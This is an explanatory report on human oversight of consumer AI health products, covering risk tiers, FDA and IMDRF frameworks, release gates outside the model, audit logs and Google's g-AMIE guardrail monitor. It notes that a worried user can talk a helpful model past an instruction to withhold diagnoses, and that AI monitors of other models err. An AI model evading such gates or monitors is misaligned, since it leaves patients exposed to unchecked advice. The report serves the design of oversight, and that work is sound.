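# Human Oversight in Consumer AI Health Products: Risk Tiers and Review on Request

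## Consumer AI health products and the points where a person can check them

Consumer AI health products let the public ask a conversational AI medical questions and get answers within seconds, usually without a clinician reading them first. People use them to make sense of a lab result, ask about a symptom or medicine, or prepare for an appointment. Some products can now read a user's medical records and smartwatch data, and in a few places an AI can renew a prescription. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, date the move from prototypes to products linked to medical records to the months between late 2025 and early 2026. In January, OpenAI counted more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Its July announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), put the figure at more than 300 million.

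An output is anything such a product gives a user or does for them, including answers, interpretations, recommendations, and actions such as renewals. Human oversight means the arrangements for people to check those outputs, which differ widely between companies.

### ChatGPT Health and Doctronic

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI now calls Health in ChatGPT, began in January 2026 as a separate space inside the chatbot for a limited group of testers, and OpenAI opened it to US users in July. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can connect Apple Health, records from US hospital systems, and accounts at the primary-care company One Medical or the lab-testing company Function Health. ChatGPT can then draw on that data in any conversation. It can compare a new result with earlier ones, summarize what has changed since the last appointment, or explain a lab value when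 the user selects it. It can also send unrequested updates, for example when a new record arrives. It cannot write to a provider's records or to Apple Health.

Every plan from Free to Pro includes ChatGPT Health. At launch OpenAI limited it to adults, but by November the help page had instructions for parents to turn it off on a linked teenager's account. The Android version arrived in late November, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, adds that the rollout is for US users and includes the desktop app and Dots, OpenAI's proactive assistant. In mid-November there was no release date for other countries, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

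OpenAI does not say that a clinician reviews each answer. It says that ChatGPT Health supports medical care and is not for diagnosis or treatment, and it encourages people to verify important information and discuss decisions with their own provider. The product's approval steps ask users to approve how their data is used or shared, but do not check whether the medical content is right. In July, ChatGPT asked permission by default before it used connected records. Since September, new connections follow the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". ChatGPT may also ask for confirmation before it passes health information to another service.

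Doctronic, a US company, offers a free AI chat and paid video visits with physicians. The chat is anonymous by default, runs like an intake interview, and ends with possible diagnoses, a probability for each, and likely treatment plans. The user can then press "See a doctor" to talk by video within 30 minutes to a physician licensed in their state. The visit costs $39, or the usual copay for someone with insurance. The physician can diagnose, order lab tests, and prescribe medications other than controlled substances and ADHD medications. Users can't see the physician without using the AI first, because the physician relies on the AI's summary as a briefing.

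Doctronic also expanded in July by buying Summer Health, a virtual pediatric service that had handled more than 100,000 text encounters, as Pennic (2026) reported in *Doctronic Acquires Virtual Pediatric Platform Summer Health to Expand AI Primary Care*. In Utah, Doctronic's AI renews some prescriptions under a program that AP describes in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

A third kind of product is part of a health system. Atlantic Health and the company K Health put an assistant called PatientGPT into MyChart, the portal where patients see their records, and linked it to same-day virtual primary care, according to *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026).

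### One question, from the rulebook to the complaint

Suppose a man of 60 takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and gets a potassium result above the normal range. He asks an AI health product what the result means and whether he should stop taking the drug. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and very high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, but stopping a blood-pressure drug without advice also has dangers. A person could act on his question at five points.

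People write the rules that the AI follows long before the man with high potassium types anything, and they never see his case. At Doctronic, board-certified physicians write and update the medical guidelines that the AI works from. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians, spread over 60 countries according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* (2026). These physicians invent realistic cases and write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer should do, and OpenAI scores its models against them. The rules also determine whether the AI answers at all, and opinions on this differ a lot. When a user sends lab results and asks for lifestyle coaching, Liu and Liu would have the system give general lifestyle education, decline to interpret the results and refer the user to a clinician. OpenAI offers the interpretation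 of lab results as one of its main features.

A person can next check the AI's answer after it is drafted and before the man sees it. In *pre-release review*, a reviewer, normally a licensed clinician, has to approve an output before it reaches the user or takes effect. This requires a *release gate*, which is software outside the AI model that blocks the output until a stated condition, such as the reviewer's approval, is met. Pre-release review is the strongest check on any single answer, but the man has to wait for it. OpenAI reports that physicians extensively tested Health in ChatGPT "before release", but they tested the product before it launched, and nobody approved this man's answer. Neither OpenAI nor Doctronic describes a clinician's approval step for ordinary chat answers.

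A case can also pass from the AI to a person during the conversation. This is called *escalation*, and a rule, the AI, the patient or a pharmacist can trigger it. A *hard stop* is a condition that always ends automated handling, however confident the AI may be. If the man adds that his heart has been fluttering since the morning, a product could treat palpitations with high potassium as a hard stop. A warning message does less than either, because it brings nobody into the case and relies on the man to read it, believe it and go for help. Doctronic has a screen that suggests an emergency room and 911, and OpenAI trains its models to recognize when someone may need urgent care, an ability that outside researchers have tested.

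A clinician can still check the answer after the man has received it. *Retrospective review* is a check on an output that has already taken effect, and a *sampled audit* is retrospective review of a random share of outputs. A reviewer who reads the exchange that evening can phone the man, but a review three weeks later mostly helps other people, for example if the reviewer notices that the AI keeps overlooking lisinopril's effect on potassium. Somebody then needs the power to act on the finding. Liu and Liu describe graduated steps for critical events: ending the affected conversation, disabling the faulty feature, or suspending the whole application. In their worked example, an imaginary mental-health service for people aged 13 to 25, the operator suspends the feature within 24 hours where technically feasible. They present the response scheme as conceptual, so there is no evidence yet of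 how well it works.

Finally, the man may doubt the answer and ask for a person to look at it. *Review on request* means that a person with authority to change an output examines it because the user asked. Some laws give people a right to this for certain decisions. Doctronic's video visit is similar, but the physician receives the AI's summary, questions the patient and forms a fresh opinion rather than ruling on the AI's answer. That may well serve him better, since the physician can order a repeat potassium test. But Doctronic describes no step in which the physician marks the AI's output as wrong and sends the correction back, without which the next person with the same question can get the same mistake.

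### What "tier" means

The word "tier" has several unrelated uses in this field. An *oversight tier* is a class of outputs that get the same kind and amount of human checking because they carry similar risk. It belongs to the output, and neither to the user nor to the product as a whole. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, give the reason: a single session can run from low-risk functions, such as general health education, to high-risk ones, such as advice about medication. The man's two questions arrived in one message and belong in different tiers. (Liu and Liu also write of risk tiers, but theirs are levels of certification for whole systems.)

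Companies use "tier" for what a customer pays. When Health in ChatGPT launched, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health. Clinics and support desks use the word for staff seniority, so a case might go up a tier from a nurse to a family doctor or a cardiologist. The customer's plan, the reviewer's seniority and the danger to the patient vary independently. High potassium is equally dangerous on a free or a paid plan, and the right reviewer for it might be quite junior. From here on, "tier" alone means the oversight tier.

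Charging extra for a clinician's attention raises a question of fairness, because the amount of checking then depends on the user's money rather than the danger of the answer. Liu and Liu warn of a "digital inverse care law", under which people with the greatest health needs may get the weaker service because subscriptions reserve better reasoning and personalization for paying users. The concern applies at least as strongly to access to a physician. Physicians do have to earn a living, however, and Doctronic fairly points out that urgent care often costs hundreds of dollars, so a free chat with a $39 visit behind it may reach people who would otherwise see no one.

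Charging for a new consultation is normal medical practice, but charging a user to find out whether an answer the product has already given him is dangerous is harder to defend, because the company created that risk and he often has no way of knowing it exists.

### Oversight that comes late

When a company adds human checking after building a product instead of planning it beforehand, the check tends to shrink to a disclaimer or a "talk to a doctor" button. Both rely on the user to notice that something is wrong, which is hard without medical training. Liu and Liu put the number of Americans with limited health literacy at about 80 million. They argue for active safety mechanisms beyond disclaimers. For medication questions, they want escalation triggers built into the system's logic, because users may not recognize when a question is beyond what they can safely manage alone. Disclaimers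 can also stop matching the product. Doctronic's chat displays the line "Licensed doctors make all final treatment decisions", but according to the company's FAQ, no physician needs to approve each prescription renewal in Utah.

Well-meaning teams also release AI answers before anyone reviews them, for practical reasons. By the time they think about review, the product already delivers each answer as soon as the AI writes it. Holding answers back requires somewhere to store the drafts, a screen that explains the delay, and a plan for users who give up waiting. It also makes the product slower, and speed is much of the appeal. Doctronic, for example, promises answers "in seconds, not days".

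Among people with early access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated space, so OpenAI made connected data available in any chat. This made the product more convenient, but it also weakened the separate space as a natural place for a check. Once a question about restaurants can draw on an allergy record, software has to identify which outputs are medical before anyone can hold them or send them for review. Liu and Liu see the same difficulty with consent. Finding health content in a general chatbot could mean scanning everything people write, which creates another privacy problem.

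A reviewer also needs a case file containing the question, the answer, the data the AI had, the model version and the time. Xie and colleagues suggest measuring how complete this information is as one sign of whether anyone can be held accountable for AI advice. Products often discard it, sometimes for good reasons. An anonymous Doctronic chat is lost when the browser closes, unless the user has exported a summary. When a ChatGPT user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days but keeps the conversation until the user deletes it, so an answer can remain after some of the data behind it has been deleted.

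Doctronic's consultation summary, which follows the format physicians use for their own notes, fills part of this gap. But the AI writes the summary, so if it never asked about palpitations, the summary will not mention them. As a compromise between privacy and review, Liu and Liu suggest an encrypted store with restricted access that deletes its contents after a short period unless someone reports possible harm.

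A clinician also has to be on duty when a user asks for a review. Doctronic's button works because the company has physicians available around the clock in all 50 states. Users in other countries can use the chat but can't reach a physician. Staffing is much harder at OpenAI's scale. If each of its 300 million weekly health users asked one question a week, and a clinician took five minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take 25 million hours a week, or 625,000 clinicians working full time. A large company could hire the 625 clinicians needed to check one answer in a thousand, but it would need a reliable way to choose those answers.

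## Sorting a product's outputs into risk tiers

Oversight tiers are one way to choose which outputs a clinician should check. Clinicians and engineers write the sorting rules in advance, and software applies them to each output. The rules have to be based on an estimate of how much harm an output could do if it were wrong and the user relied on it.

### What makes an output risky

The severity of the possible harm matters most. A poor sleep tip may make the man with high potassium lose a night's sleep, while poor advice about his heart could kill him. Severity depends on his data as well as on the topic. A potassium level of 5.2 mmol/L is slightly above most laboratories' normal range and 6.5 is usually an emergency, yet an AI can explain both numbers in nearly the same words.

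The man can recover from some mistakes. If he skips one lisinopril tablet on bad advice, he can take the next one, but a cardiac arrest can't be undone. How soon he will act also matters. A reviewer has a few hours to correct advice to skip tonight's tablet, but weeks to correct advice to raise the matter at next month's appointment.

Personal advice carries more risk than general facts. A patient taking lisinopril could read in the leaflet that comes with the tablets that the drug can raise potassium. If a product tells him "Lisinopril raised your potassium," it is making a judgment about him, and he is more likely to act on it. Google used this distinction when it built a diagnostic AI that may not give individualized medical advice until a physician approves the advice.

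Finally, another person may catch an error before it causes harm. A pharmacist who fills a renewal can notice a wrong dose or a drug interaction, but may never see the potassium result. This protection should therefore lower the tier only for errors the pharmacist can notice.

It is safer to start from severity and reversibility, raise the tier for personal or urgent advice, and lower it only where someone else actually checks. A company shouldn't average these factors, because a low score for "personal" could then cancel out a risk of death. Liu and Liu add a factor for the whole system, the number of people it reaches. Among 300 million weekly users, an error that harms one in 100,000 would harm about 3,000 people a week, which is a reason to audit even low tiers.

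### The regulators' matrix

Regulators have sorted medical software by risk for more than a decade. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published *Software as a Medical Device*. It puts each product in one of four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on the patient's condition and what the software's information is for.

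| Purpose of the information | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inform management | I | I | II |
| To drive management | I | II | III |
| To treat or diagnose | II | III | IV |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely care is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or a similar decline in health. In a serious condition, good care prevents unnecessary procedures or lasting damage, but it isn't normally time-critical. Non-serious conditions change slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment. Information used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. Information used to drive management guides the next test or treatment, and information used to inform management only sets out options or gathers data. Software that reads brain scans to choose a stroke treatment is in Category IV, and software that stores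 blood-pressure readings for a doctor is in Category I.

Under a note in the document, IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without professional support. The "serious" category therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot that people use alone. IMDRF's examples don't always follow the note clearly. A calculator that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to take is in Category II, as an aid to treatment in a serious condition. Under the note, it would move to Category III for a patient without professional support.

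IMDRF wrote the matrix to give regulators and manufacturers a common vocabulary, not as a legal classification. It works well for software with a single use, but a chatbot has many. The category depends on the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for, and software for several conditions takes the highest category that applies to any of them. A chatbot that diagnoses anything would therefore be in Category IV for all its outputs, including sleep tips. If its manufacturer described it as providing only information, its advice about a heart drug could drop to Category II. IMDRF (2025) has since built on the matrix with examples that link features of medical software to particular risks.

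### How the FDA treats software that advises patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a different question: whether a piece of software is a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress took some software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall in March, explains the four tests that such software has to pass:

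- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms or a single lab result.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation independently.

Software that advises patients or caregivers fails the test about professionals. The FDA states in its current guidance, reissued on January 29, 2026, that such software meets the definition of a device. A tool that reads the man's potassium result and lists options for his doctor can fall outside device regulation, but a tool that sends him the same list can't use this exemption.

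The FDA's 2019 draft guidance on clinical decision support covered software for patients and caregivers and used IMDRF's risk analysis to identify devices that might not need oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*. Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that the final version dropped a proposed policy of not enforcing the rules for certain low-risk patient tools. The FDA still doesn't pursue every product that meets the definition of a device. For patient software, its 2026 guidance refers companies to older policies on mobile apps and wellness products, and to the IMDRF matrix for help assessing risk.

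In the same month, the FDA updated its wellness policy, *General Wellness* (2026), which covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, low-risk software that encourages healthy living without referring to disease is not a device. If the software links healthy habits to a lower risk or impact of certain chronic diseases, the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists healthy eating and stress management among the permitted wellness claims. The policy easily covers a sleep tip, but not an explanation of the man's potassium.

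Both January documents help a company work out which rules apply before it sells a product, but neither covers whether a clinician should read a particular answer. The FDA (2026) came closer to answering that question in August, when it asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices. The paper rates risk on two axes: how far the software directs or takes action, and how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be.

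*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes how the FDA ranked its examples by risk. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, as is advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin, although the software takes no action itself in either case. An AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA also counts sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm.

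These axes suit a chatbot better than the IMDRF matrix does, because they separate advice from action and apply to each function. But the paper is not guidance, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that the paper doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority for these approaches. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how closely the FDA would scrutinize functions in each part of the grid. The comment period closed on October 19, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments.

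The FDA suggests that patient-facing functions may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognize errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes any such presumption, contrasting a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate medication change. The Chamber is right that these tools differ, but the appointment makes the first one safer, and without it the patient's difficulty in spotting errors matters again.

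The Chamber also wants the risk rating to account for any human who reviews the output before the clinical decision. That is reasonable when the FDA judges a whole product, but it is circular when the tier determines whether an output needs human review. If a clinician's review lowers an output to a tier that needs no review, the company can remove the clinician, and the original risk returns. A company should therefore set the tier without counting its own reviewers.

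### Harm from what the AI leaves out

Some of the most dangerous answers contain no diagnosis, drug name or dose, because the harm comes from something they leave out. A simple sorting rule that searches for those three things would miss these answers.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 100 cases based on messages that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Twenty-nine board-certified physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, with three scoring each action from 1 to 9. A good plan includes any action scored 7 or more, so leaving one out is an *error of omission*. Recommending an action scored 3 or less is an *error of commission*. Scores of 1 and 9 mark potential for severe harm, and all three physicians had to agree on that rating. An AI grader then compared each system's written plan with the physicians' ratings, and agreed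 with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

The current version compares 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. The plans had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

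The ratings are of written plans that no patient followed. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might also leave out of a short reply. The rates don't transfer directly to consumer chat, because doctors wrote the original questions. A patient may not know which facts to mention, so omissions could well be a bigger problem in a consumer product.

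Suppose the AI tells the man, "Slightly high potassium is common and often harmless. Mention it at your next appointment." This answer doesn't include a question about palpitations or suggest a prompt repeat test. A rule based only on the answer's text might still put it in the same tier as a sleep tip, because the answer names no drug and makes no diagnosis. The product should therefore set a minimum tier from his question and records before the AI drafts an answer, and raise it if the draft is riskier. Clinicians can also list what an answer to a common high-risk question must contain, much as the NOHARM panel did, and software can hold any draft that lacks an item.

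Sorting outputs into risk tiers misses cases where the AI should have sent something but didn't. Health in ChatGPT, for example, can send an update when a new record arrives. If a dangerous potassium result came in and the AI sent nothing, there would be no output to sort. An audit therefore has to sample incoming records and questions as well as answers.

Adding a clinician does not always fix omissions. In a randomized part of the study, 101 US generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with AI help and some without. AI help improved the plans, but Wu and colleagues found that physicians often left out appropriate steps the AI had suggested. At its town hall, the FDA warned that people who rely on software may fail to act because it didn't prompt them.

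The result for doing nothing is also a reason not to put too many outputs in the highest tiers. While an answer waits for approval, the man has no advice unless the product sends him something in the meantime. An hour's delay is far less dangerous than never acting, but a delay of several days could do more harm than an imperfect answer.

### Five outputs from one product

The table sorts five things a single product might tell the man or do for him. No regulator prescribes these tiers, and clinicians could reasonably disagree about some of them.

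| Output | Main reasons for the tier | Tier and human check |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep tip: "Keep a regular bedtime and avoid coffee after lunch." | Mild, reversible harm; general advice | Tier 1: sampled audit at a low rate |
| Lab-result explanation: "Your potassium is above the normal range. Lisinopril is one possible cause." | Could reassure him wrongly; uses his data | Tier 2: immediate release; same-day review if the result passes a limit set by clinicians, and a sampled audit of the rest |
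| Personal diagnosis: "Lisinopril has probably raised your potassium." | Could hide another cause, such as kidney disease; he is likely to believe it | Tier 3: pre-release review by a physician who reads his records |
| Medication change: "Stop lisinopril until you repeat the test." | Possible severe harm; he may act tonight | Tier 4: pre-release review by a prescriber who talks to him first, within a short time limit |
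| Prescription renewal: 90 more days of lisinopril at the same dose | Takes effect without further thought from him; a pharmacist sees it, perhaps without the lab result | Tier 3: pre-release review by a prescriber, with a hard stop for high potassium |

The lab-result explanation is the hardest to place because people disagree about whether an AI should interpret results at all. Tier 2 is a compromise that works only for results below an emergency limit. If a result is high enough that it could be an emergency, same-day review is too slow, and the product should send the user for urgent care at once.

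Renewing the prescription is an action, and the man could then take the tablets for three months without asking another question. It may still look safer than the diagnosis because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose. Doctronic's AI already renews some prescriptions in Utah without a physician approving each one, which in effect places those renewals in a lower tier.

The IMDRF matrix would probably put the diagnosis in Category IV, because the man is using the product alone, and the medication change in Category III, because it resembles the insulin calculator, which IMDRF counts as driving clinical management. For human review, the medication change should rank higher, because he can stop taking a tablet tonight but may do nothing in response to a diagnosis.

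### When a conversation changes tier

A conversation can change tiers within a single feature. Giving each feature a fixed tier, such as Tier 1 for the sleep coach and Tier 4 for the medication assistant, might be simpler, but it would misclassify some outputs. The man could open the sleep coach and ask why he wakes at three in the morning. If the AI answers with a tip about coffee, that output is Tier 1. Then he mentions that his heart is racing when he wakes, which is a symptom. The AI finds his potassium result in the connected records, and he asks whether to skip tomorrow's lisinopril. The conversation has now moved to Tier 4, and his racing heart alone could trigger a hard stop.

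The FDA's discussion paper recognizes this problem. According to Innolitics, the agency would assess whole conversations along realistic paths, because a chat that begins with information can end up telling someone what to do. The product therefore has to set the tier again after every message and whenever new data arrives, and recheck its earlier answers. If the AI had said earlier that waking at night is usually due to stress, that answer became more dangerous once he mentioned his heart, and a reviewer should see it.

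The tier should not fall just because a user changes the subject. If he asks for a recipe after mentioning palpitations, the recipe can be low-risk, but the unanswered question about his heart still needs attention. The software that assigns tiers may also react too much to wording. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the recommendations. A company that uses a language model to sort outputs should test whether the same question gets the same tier when users phrase it differently.

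Some messages ask for things in different tiers. For these, Liu and Liu propose a split reply, with general advice from the AI and a referral for the rest, so that the user doesn't have to wait for simple advice. However, they warn that lab values in the same message can influence the part meant to be general, and they suggest hiding the restricted data from the system while it writes that part.

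Hiding the data can create a new danger. Many people with high blood pressure benefit from replacing ordinary salt with a potassium-based substitute, so an AI without access to the man's potassium result might recommend one, which could harm him. The part of the system that writes general advice may not need his potassium value, but it does need instructions on what to avoid. If the product can't separate the two parts safely, the whole reply belongs in the higher tier.

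### Calling advice "information"

Tiers also give companies a reason to misdescribe their outputs. If "advice" needs a physician's review and "information" doesn't, a company saves money by calling an output information. A chatbot could replace "Stop lisinopril" with "Some people in your situation stop lisinopril", and a user might stop taking the drug after reading either sentence.

Health companies have used labels this way before. In *Striking a Balance*, Perakslis, Nolen and colleagues describe sleep products that fall outside FDA rules because their makers sell them as "wellness" or "lifestyle" products and don't claim to detect sleep apnea. They also describe the Owlet Smart Sock, a baby monitor that its maker had not classed as a medical device. Parents had already bought the sock by the time the FDA decided that it was one and a warning letter caused Owlet to stop selling it. The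 U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar point from the industry's side, arguing that if a small difference in category brings a large difference in rules, manufacturers may design products to avoid the stricter category instead of to reduce risk.

The best reply is to set the tier by what the output leads people to do. The FDA's discussion paper takes this approach, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. The Chamber accepts that point but also asks for positive criteria and worked examples. That request is fair, since two reviewers could easily disagree about how to classify a phrase like "some people in your situation". Getting rid of tiers would not help, because if every medical output needed the same expensive review, companies would gain even more by calling their outputs non-medical.

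Liu and Liu would apply the same principle to whole products through risk-tiered certification. Outside auditors, either accredited or authorized by a regulator, would test what a system can do. A "wellness" app that gives medication advice would have to meet the requirements for medication advice. App stores or insurers could refuse products without a certificate, and a new model or a new link to personal data might require recertification. Liu and Liu describe these as conceptual proposals. Even if a whole product were certified, the company would still have to sort each output into a risk tier.

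Outside clinicians can check that sorting by taking a random sample of outputs, assigning tiers without seeing the company's choices, and publishing how often the company chose a lower tier than they did. The company can also make mislabeling less profitable by raising the audit rate gradually between tiers, for example from 1% to 5% to 20%, so that moving an output down one tier saves little. The step up to pre-release review can't be gradual, because an answer is either held for review or released without it, so outside clinicians should look most closely at the outputs a company has placed just below that step.

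## Holding an output until a clinician approves it

A release gate enforces review before release by giving each draft a state and allowing only certain changes from one state to another. For the man with high potassium, the draft might be the personal diagnosis "Lisinopril has probably raised your potassium," and a physician should read it before the man sees it.

### From draft to release

| State | What it means | What can come next |
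|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The AI has written the answer, and software has assigned its tier | Held, or released at once if the tier needs no approval |
| Held | The draft waits in a queue, and the man has a message explaining the wait | Under review |
| Under review | A physician has opened the case, and nobody else can change it | Approved, edited or rejected; held again if the physician leaves it unfinished |
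| Edited | The physician has changed the wording | Approved or rejected |
| Approved | The physician has accepted one exact version | Released |
| Rejected | The physician has decided against sending the draft | The physician contacts the man or requests a new draft |
| Released | The man has the answer | Any correction starts as a new draft |

Companies could divide the process differently, but approval should always apply only to the exact wording reviewed and the information it was based on. If the man reports a fluttering heart before the draft is sent, the diagnosis may still be right, but he now needs urgent help more than an explanation. The gate should cancel the draft, even if a physician approved it a minute earlier.

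A physician who rejects a draft should also have to choose what reply the man gets instead before closing the case, because in Wu and colleagues' study, doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than any AI system's plan.

### Why the block sits outside the model

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call instruction-following alone "an insufficient safeguard", because patients understandably ask for a diagnosis and a model tuned to be helpful may give one. Telling the AI in its standing instructions to withhold a diagnosis until a physician approves it would be simpler, and language models usually follow such instructions, but a worried user may keep asking.

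When the gate is outside the model, the AI can add drafts to a queue but can't send messages to the user or orders to a pharmacy. A separate program sends a draft only after finding an approval from a clinician's account that matches it word for word. If the user persuades the AI to write a diagnosis, the diagnosis still goes into the queue. The program should also block by default, so that nothing is sent if it crashes or can't reach the record of approvals.

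Clinician approval covers only the outputs that are held for review. An AI has to ask a patient questions before it can draft an answer, and a conversation would be impossible if a physician had to approve every question. The questions therefore go straight to the patient, and one can include a diagnosis, as in "Since lisinopril raised your potassium, do you also take ibuprofen?" Google's researchers added a second AI model to the conversation to catch such replies.

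### What the log must record

Each change of state should create an entry in an audit log that staff can add to but not alter. Each entry should include the time, the account responsible, the exact text before and after any edit, and the reason for an edit or rejection. The log should also show which model version wrote the draft, what patient data the model received, and which rule determined the risk tier.

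The model version matters because companies change models while a product is running. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with 100 clinic patients. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. If a product's errors rise after such a switch, investigators need to know which model produced each answer.

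The log should also record whether the clinician opened the case. In the same study, the patients' own clinicians received AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having no chance to review this material. Another 38 appointments had no survey, so the surveys can't show whether the clinician read it. Software can record when someone opens a case and how long it stays open, although that doesn't prove they read it carefully.

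### If no reviewer answers

The draft should stay blocked if no reviewer answers. If a timer releases unread drafts, the review only delays them, and it fails on the busiest days, when mistakes are most likely to get through.

The product therefore needs a review deadline for each tier and a named person to act when a reviewer misses it. If the man has asked whether to skip tonight's lisinopril, the software might alert a second prescriber after 10 minutes and the clinician in charge of the shift after 20. At 30 minutes, it could tell him that nobody has reviewed his question, give him the number of a nurse line, and list the symptoms that need emergency care. Clinicians can write and approve that message in advance, so it can go out without further review. These deadlines are illustrations, and a company should base its own on the harm that waiting could do.

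Some delays are easy to prevent. A prescription renewal request can enter the queue a week before the tablets run out, so that a day's wait does no harm. If a physician opens a case and is then called away, the case should return to the queue within minutes. When the queue is too long to meet the deadlines, the product should tell users before they spend 20 minutes describing their symptoms.

### g-AMIE: an interview without advice

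AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. In July 2025 its researchers described a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, that interviews the patient but leaves any diagnosis or treatment to a physician. They call this *asynchronous oversight* because the physician reviews the case after the interview, at a convenient time.

Everything depends on what g-AMIE may not say. Vedadi and colleagues define *individualized medical advice* as either of the following:

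- A diagnosis: telling this patient which specific condition explains the symptoms, past illnesses or test results.
- Management advice: suggesting a treatment, drug, change of habits, test, referral or other step chosen to fit this patient's needs and goals.

This definition is broad. Tests count as management, so "Ask for a repeat potassium test" would break the rule just as "Stop lisinopril" would. A general statement that lisinopril can raise potassium would be allowed.

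The interview has three phases. In the first, g-AMIE's questions cover the main complaint, other symptoms, and the patient's medical, family and social history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the information gathered so far and uses that summary to choose the next question. It moves on once it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis) or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

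In the second phase, g-AMIE asks questions that help separate the candidates on that list. It might ask the man about kidney disease, salt substitutes and painkillers, all of which can contribute to high potassium, but he never sees the list. In the third phase, it reads its summary back, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the conversation.

A separate AI model, the *guardrail agent*, checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individualized advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to keep the conversation moving. A product built this way would need a rule for replies that still contain such advice after three attempts, such as sending a standard sentence that a clinician has already approved.

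To test the guardrail agent, the researchers had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The students agreed 80% of the time, which shows that the boundary is unclear even to people with medical training. The researchers used the labels of the two students who agreed most, and the model's judgments matched those labels in 96% of turns. At about 13 turns per conversation, a 4% error rate means roughly one misjudged turn in every two conversations. Some of these errors would only cause a needless rewrite of a harmless question. The researchers had tuned the model's instructions on the same conversations, so it might do worse on new ones.

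Google still uses one AI model to monitor another. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) describes a later system for voice and video calls in which a "Planner" monitors the conversation and checks that the "Talker" stays within safe limits. These checks are useful during a conversation, when a physician can't approve every sentence. But the monitoring model can also be wrong, so it doesn't replace holding an output until a clinician approves it.

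### The note and the clinician cockpit

After the interview, another part of g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four sections. *Subjective* covers what the patient reports, *objective* covers measurements such as blood pressure or lab results, *assessment* gives the likely diagnoses with reasons, and *plan* lists the next steps. g-AMIE writes the first two sections together, uses them to write the assessment and plan, and then drafts a plain-language message to the patient. Software forces the factual sections into a fixed structure, with "N/A" wherever the patient gave no information.

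Writing in this order can also carry an early mistake into the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues reported that the rate of invented or wrong details was 12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the physicians and 14.3% for the other clinicians who did the same job. A reviewer can't spot a missing symptom from the note alone, so they also need the original conversation.

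The researchers interviewed 10 outpatient physicians for an hour each to learn what else reviewers need. They asked each physician to imagine the AI as a trainee checking in by text before finishing a visit, then to spend 20 minutes designing a screen for approving its work. All 10 wanted the SOAP format because they had trained with it and could read it quickly. They also wanted to see the full conversation and edit every section of the note.

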